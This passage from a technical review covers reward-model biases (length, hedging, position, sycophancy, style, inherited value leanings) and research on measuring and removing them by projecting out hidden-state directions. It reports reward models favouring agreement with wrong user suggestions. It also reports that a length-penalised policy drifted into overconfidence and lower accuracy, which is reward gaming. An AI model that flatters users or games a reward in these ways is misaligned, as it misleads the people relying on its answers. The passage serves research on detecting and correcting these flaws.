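Always choosing the longer reply is right only 51.8% of the time, so the corrected probes detect something beyond length. But they show only that preference can be weakly decoded from Ouro, which is not a reward model and has no score that could use the information.

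### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues tested the other two claims on reward models. They built difference-of-means probes, much as Nadaf built concept directions. For hedging, they took the final hidden states of answers with and without a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", averaged each group, and rescaled the difference to length 1:

p = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖.

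They then removed that direction from every hidden state by projection:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

Setting α to 1 removes everything that lies along p, and a smaller value removes only some of it.

Suppose the hidden states have two numbers, w_r is (1, −2), and the reward model reads four answers to one question:

| Answer | Hidden state | Score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
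| Correct, direct | (2, 1) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 |
| Wrong, direct | (0, 1) | −2 | (−0.48, 0.36) | −1.2 |
| Correct, hedged | (5, 5) | −5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 |
| Wrong, hedged | (3, 5) | −7 | (−0.48, 0.36) | −1.2 |

The hedged answers average (4, 5) and the direct ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Before the projection, hedging lowers the score by five points, so the hedged correct answer scores below the direct wrong one. After the projection, hedging doesn't affect the score, and both correct answers score above both wrong ones.

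With a linear reward head, projecting p out of the hidden state has the same effect on the score as removing p from the reward direction. In the example, w_r · p is −1, so the new reward direction is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). Applying it to the original hidden states gives the same scores as applying the old direction to the projected ones.

The projection also widened the gap between correct and wrong answers from 2 points to 3.2, because correctness lies partly along p. With other numbers the gap could have shrunk. The method works only if hedging moves the hidden state in roughly the same direction for every question. This is true by construction in the example, but might not be in a real network.

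### Length

Fein and colleagues studied three reward models from the second Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with a concise correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution nearly three times as long. The table gives how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

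| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Padded: before | Padded: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model scored long solutions higher but could not identify correct ones, and removing the length direction eliminated its apparent ability to do so. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Removing the direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but only about a quarter of it for the Skywork Llama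 model.

A model that penalises padding can still give longer answers higher scores overall. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores correlated with answer length at between 0.27 and 0.47, possibly because longer answers there contain more useful material.

### Hedging and stated confidence

To test the effect of hedging, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four public datasets. When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the other four. After the team removed the hedging direction, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

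The reward models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score 0.7% of the time before the projection and 60.2% of the time afterwards.

Removing the direction exposed a weaker preference for confident wording that depended on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time, whether or not it ranked that answer correctly by itself. After the removal, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time on questions whose answers it ranked correctly and 33.7% of the time on those it ranked wrongly.

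Bias involving explicit statements of confidence was harder to correct. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and checked whether reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they ranked correctly. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation between confidence preference and correct ranking from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. With α at 0.5, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. In that model, the direction evidently carried useful information along with the bias.

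### Position, and the cost of the corrections

A reward model can favour the first option in a multiple-choice question even if it scores one answer at a time and so cannot favour the first of two answers. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, which preferred the last option, and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the newer models, which tended to prefer the first. Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's standard deviation to 4.3 points but barely changed some of the newer models'.

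Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and never lower than 69.3% afterwards, even with the length, hedging and position directions all removed. The test for harm was lenient because it allowed any loss smaller than five points. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points, and DeBERTa scored so close to chance that it had little accuracy to lose.

In best-of-64 sampling on general instructions, the length correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length, among answers to the same question, from 0.10 to 0.04. This is the correlation that matters, because best-of-n compares only answers to the same question. A rival method that adjusts scores for length across the whole dataset left it at 0.12, although that method nearly eliminated the correlation when all the questions were pooled. On mathematics, the length correction raised average accuracy from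 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

As another check, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each property, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For length in the AllenAI model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information a linear classifier could use. In the smallest Skywork model, AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that this model represents length along several directions.

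### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly a fault.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
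| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Nadaf's two test pairs gave the opposite result for an earlier Skywork model, but these results come from thousands of questions. They also measure a different fault from the one the flattery edits tested, since those edits mostly changed an answer's tone.

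Removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with correct suggestions and did not reliably reduce agreement with wrong ones. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the larger Skywork Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally ranked wrongly, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%, so it lost most of the benefit of a user who knew the answer. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

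The probe separates agreement from disagreement, but agreement deserves a high score only when the user is right. A correction would need to distinguish good agreement from bad, and linear classifiers did this poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. The edits show that agreement affects the score, but no single direction was found that represents only harmful agreement.

### Text that resembles a particular model's writing

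Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each language model m, they computed

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y),

the average log-probability that m assigns to each byte of an answer. They then subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models. A positive result means that the text is more typical of m than of the others.

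Across 4,800 answers and ten language models, the correlations between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was between the smallest Skywork model's scores and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and it corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, had their highest positive correlation with that same Qwen model, so a simple preference for a reward model's own family does not explain the pattern. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the tests of length and hedging, because answers typical of Qwen2.5 may also be better and the study did not edit style while keeping content fixed.

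Fein and colleagues classify both style and sycophancy as biases too complex for linear removal. Their classifier test gives only limited support for this in the case of style. Removing one direction lowered the AUC for style from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62, so most of the style information a linear classifier could detect lay along that direction.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

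A correction can pass all of these tests and still cause trouble once a policy trains on the corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of the second-series Skywork Llama model, minus a penalty for length:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

They ran the training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

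Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from length to another property that the reward model favours. A simpler cause may also contribute, since hedges and qualifications take up tokens and a length penalty directly rewards a policy for dropping them.

They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Two rewards can look equally good on the fixed set but lead a policy towards different answers outside it. The researchers recommend applying each correction to at least two policies, through best-of-n or further training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. The best-of-64 tests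 by Fein and colleagues tracked length and answer quality but not confidence or agreement, so they could also have missed a bias that moved.

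## What comes from the pretrained model and what from the preference data

A reward model that favours confident wording may have learned this from its preference pairs or inherited it from the language model it started as. The remedy depends on the source, because relabelling or replacing preference pairs may not remove a tendency that came from pretraining.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so the researchers didn't have to choose which answers to test. There were about 256,000 answers for reward models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. This method, called exhaustive token search, finds the highest- and lowest-scoring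 one-token answers with certainty. It does not extend to longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

Two of the ten models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data but started one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

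The researchers compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, or about 65% of pairs. Some of the gap between models and people is expected, because the website's visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures and a slightly different question. These differences don't explain the disagreement among the models, which all scored the same items for the same question.

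### Framing, frequent words and groups of people

The researchers also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. When they asked for the best, scores varied more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones in nine of the ten models. When they asked for the worst, scores varied more among unpleasant words in five of the ten. Christian and colleagues compare this to a human framing effect, in which people pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad ones when rejecting it. A simpler explanation may be that reward models make finer distinctions among plausible answers, which are pleasant words when the question asks for the best thing and unpleasant words when it asks for the worst.

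Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models with "best", eight with "greatest" and seven with "worst". Pleasant words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis holding pleasantness constant. The effect then appeared in two models with "best", five with "greatest" and eight with "worst". The researchers suggest that the reward models retain some of the pretrained model's tendency to give common words higher probability.

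Words for some groups of people scored very low. "Black people" was about 200th of some 7,500 items in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st in the models' rankings. In a separate search, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which suggests that the model penalises the word itself. Christian and colleagues think the cause is harmlessness training, in which such words appear mostly in rejected answers. This is plausible, but they did not check it against the training data.

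### How much the starting model explains

To find out why some reward models rank words alike, the researchers regressed the correlation between each pair of models on what the two had in common. A shared starting model alone explained 27% of the variance. When the regression also included developer, parameter count and RewardBench position, RewardBench position accounted for nearly all of the explained variance. The best-fitting version kept only RewardBench position (coefficient 0.69) and starting model (coefficient 0.05).

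Christian and colleagues conclude that the starting model has an effect of its own. The ten models in the sample are only weak evidence for this, because three of the four built on Gemma ranked highest and the six built on Llama ranked below them. The regression therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of the starting model from that of the reward model's quality. Separating them requires training reward models that differ only in their starting model.

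### "Freedom" and "Love"

In a narrower follow-up in 2026, Christian and colleagues compared how the same ten reward models ranked two groups of words as answers to 54 prompts. Psychologists had sorted the words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, the higher average would exceed about two-thirds of the other family's results.

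The preference is relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The reversal for "worst" is good evidence that the scores reflect the meaning of the answer, since a model that scored the word "love" highly whatever the question would not show it. The evidence is weaker for words about five moral concerns, which the researchers also tested. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that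 ranked the words higher for "best" also ranked them higher for "worst".

### The same split before reward training

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the words as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

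They also compared whole vocabularies. As with the implicit reward in DPO, the difference between two models' log-probabilities for an answer can serve as a reward, here the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw difference is a poor guide, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

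where p is Gemma's probability for the token, q is Llama's, and MWLR stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁸ under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.2, but its MWLR is only about 0.00000005. A word that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of just 1.6 and an MWLR of 0.48.

As a check, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this version with the original, using the same prompt format as in the fine-tuning, those words ranked as the top ten.

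Of the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR between the two models, at 0.50. The asterisks that mark bold text had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. Asterisks can rank this way because the measure detects any difference in what the models tend to write, including formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. All 21 pairings used the same question, so they show that this one contrast is stable across each family but provide little evidence about other values.

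### Training runs that differ only in the starting model

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The team used the same pairs and settings for both and ran the token search after every 1,000 updates.

During training on the 77,000 cleaned Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first measurement, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 updates, and then stayed roughly constant. The models moved towards each other, with Gemma's scores rising for agency words such as "choice" and falling for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "decision". Individual words kept changing rank after the gap had settled. In the Llama-based model, roughly one pair of tokens in eight was ordered differently at 4,000 updates than in the final ranking (τ of about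 0.75).

The team then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. The gap became small only at about 100,000 pairs. Larger datasets also meant more updates, since every run made two passes over its data. But on the Skywork data, the gap stopped shrinking before half the updates were done, so the extra pairs probably mattered more than the extra updates.

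The 100,000 figure does not apply to all reward models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during training, and at 106,000 pairs it still differed from the other two. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which could also keep a reward model closer to its starting point than training the whole network would.

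These runs show that the starting model affects the scores, but how it does so is unknown. The reward head starts with random weights, so anything the reward model inherits must come through the layers below the head. The hidden state may reflect how expected a word was, and the head may learn to reward expected words because natural-sounding answers usually win comparisons. This would also explain the higher scores for common words. Christian and colleagues did not test any mechanism and say that finding one will require examining the networks' internals.

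### What one-word answers can show

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, object that it is unclear how the token search extends to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can study. But they reply that the results held with 54 prompts instead of 3, and that searches for longer answers gave similar patterns.

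Neither reply fully answers the objection. The 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, made by combining three adjectives for good and three for bad with three endings, such as "ever" and "of all time", and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. This variation rules out an accident of phrasing, but the difference could still be specific to questions about the best and worst thing.

The searches for longer answers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One high-scoring result contained the warm but ungrammatical phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The researchers describe these searches for only one Gemma-based model, so the results can't confirm that Gemma and Llama also differ on longer answers.

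One-word tests may also exaggerate how much a reward model inherits from its starting model. Preference pairs consist mostly of full answers, and training has little direct effect on scores for text unlike anything in the pairs, such as a single word. The starting model may therefore influence the score of a single word more than that of an ordinary paragraph.

The search gives the exact ranking of every possible answer to one question, without sampling or choosing examples. This proves that two reward models trained on identical pairs can have different preferences. Christian and colleagues trained no policies, so they did not test whether a policy would pick up the difference. Malik and colleagues advise building a reward model from the same starting model as the policy. Following this advice could make such a leaning harder to correct, because both networks would begin with it.

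### What a dataset can measure

The preference data limits what a reward model can learn in a way that is easy to overlook. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels cannot reveal whether people like formality. Movva and colleagues call the properties that vary between the answers a dataset's measurable preferences, and the properties that predict which answer wins its expressed preferences. Their method finds both:

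1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that summarises its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's vector from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the property.
3. GPT-5 describes each feature from five pairs that activate it strongly. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its activity.
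4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first three steps don't use the labels, so developers can run them before paying for any. The autoencoder takes the text of the pairs as input, not a reward model's hidden states. Its features therefore describe the data a reward model learns from, and the reward model may use other features.

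The team applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different things. The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the subject. The answers in Community Alignment come from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift.

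This distinction suggests that inherited leanings are most likely to last where the preference pairs offer no contrast, because a property that is equal in both answers of a pair contributes almost nothing to the update of the reward direction. If no pair contrasts independence with companionship, for example, training should do little to change how the network scores them. Nobody appears to have tested this by checking whether the gap between Llama and Gemma closes faster on pairs that contrast agency with communion.

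### What annotators express

On five of the datasets, Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model with 0.766, where 0.5 is chance. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so a short list of properties explains some datasets far better than others. As another check, the features can be compared with annotators' own explanations. In Community Alignment, 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% mentioned at least one of four random inactive features.

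The datasets often disagree about what makes an answer better:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
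| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF matches the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, although those models were mostly trained on other data. The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect annotators' dislike of digressions rather than of environmentalism. Three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the rejected answers often brought up the environment where it was irrelevant, such as in advice on formal clothes. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere.

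Developers often combine datasets like these, so a reward model may train on contradictory labels. In early experiments for the second Skywork series, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. Annotators within one dataset can also disagree in ways that an average hides. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer prose to lists, despite the strong overall preference for lists.

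These estimates are correlations, but one experiment changed the data directly. The researchers took the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a request, reversed up to 1,000 of their labels, and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, and the other scores stayed about the same. A small number of labels can substantially change how a reward model treats refusals, while tens of thousands of pairs did not close the gap between "Freedom" and "Love". The results probably differ because LMArena contains many pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer.

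### Whether AI labels favour different properties

If the labels shape what a reward model learns, AI labels might produce different internal features from human labels. The labels themselves, at least, clearly differ. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the same kind of autoencoder to 27,734 pairs from LMArena, Community Alignment and PRISM, and compared the human labels with new ones from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

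People and models agreed on roughly 70% of the pairs. All three models favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. Fulfilling a harmful request helped an answer about six points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-5.1 and the voters must have applied nearly opposite standards. On the academic questions, for example, Reddit users tended to favour short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to favour longer, more formal ones.

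Other comparisons find the same kind of difference. For reports written by data-analysis agents, *DSArena* (2026) found that AI judges gave more weight than people did to the number of tool calls and files, and less to figures. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories from models with and without step-by-step reasoning. An AI judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred them in 55.2%, with large differences between annotators. The judge's scores also tracked surface features more broadly, and were higher for stories with shorter sentences.

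No published study appears to have compared the internals of reward models that differ only in who labelled their pairs, so differences in labels can't be assumed to produce differences inside the models. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compares training on human and machine-made data of several kinds, including preferences, and reports worse performance from the machine-made data. Like the RLAIF experiments of 2023, it compares the trained models' behaviour rather than their internals.

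### An experiment that would test it

Wedgwood and colleagues already have the data for a first test, with human labels and three sets of AI labels for the same pairs. Researchers could train one reward model on each set, using the same starting model, order of pairs and initial reward head, and repeat this with several random seeds. A difference between the models trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels could be attributed to the labels only if it exceeded the difference between seeds.

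The experiment would also need a second, independent set of human labels. People and models agree 70% of the time, about as often as labellers in the early RLHF projects agreed with one another. Two reward models trained on different people's labels might therefore differ as much as one trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels. AI labels also tend to be less noisy, which widens the score gaps, so the comparison should use the directions of the reward vectors instead of their lengths. Adding random errors to the AI labels until they are as noisy as the human ones would test whether noise explains the result.

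The simplest version would freeze every layer below the reward head. Both reward models would then read identical hidden states, and for any answer their scores would differ by

r_AI − r_human = (w_AI − w_human) · h + constant.

The entire effect of changing the labeller would lie along one known direction, w_AI − w_human. Researchers could use controlled edits to test whether adding formality, a refusal or a list moves an answer along this direction.

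A second version would train the whole network, because the labels might also change which features the lower layers compute. The two models' hidden states would no longer be directly comparable, so researchers would have to test each model separately. They could use the six probes built by Huo and colleagues to check which properties can be read from the hidden states, then remove the direction for each property and measure how much the scores change. Adjusting the reward head might be enough to correct a bias from AI labels if both models represented the same properties with different weights, but it could not restore a distinction that one model had lost and the other had kept.

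Training both versions from Llama and from Gemma would show whether the labeller or the starting model matters more. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the starting model would still have a visible effect after training on only about 28,000 pairs.
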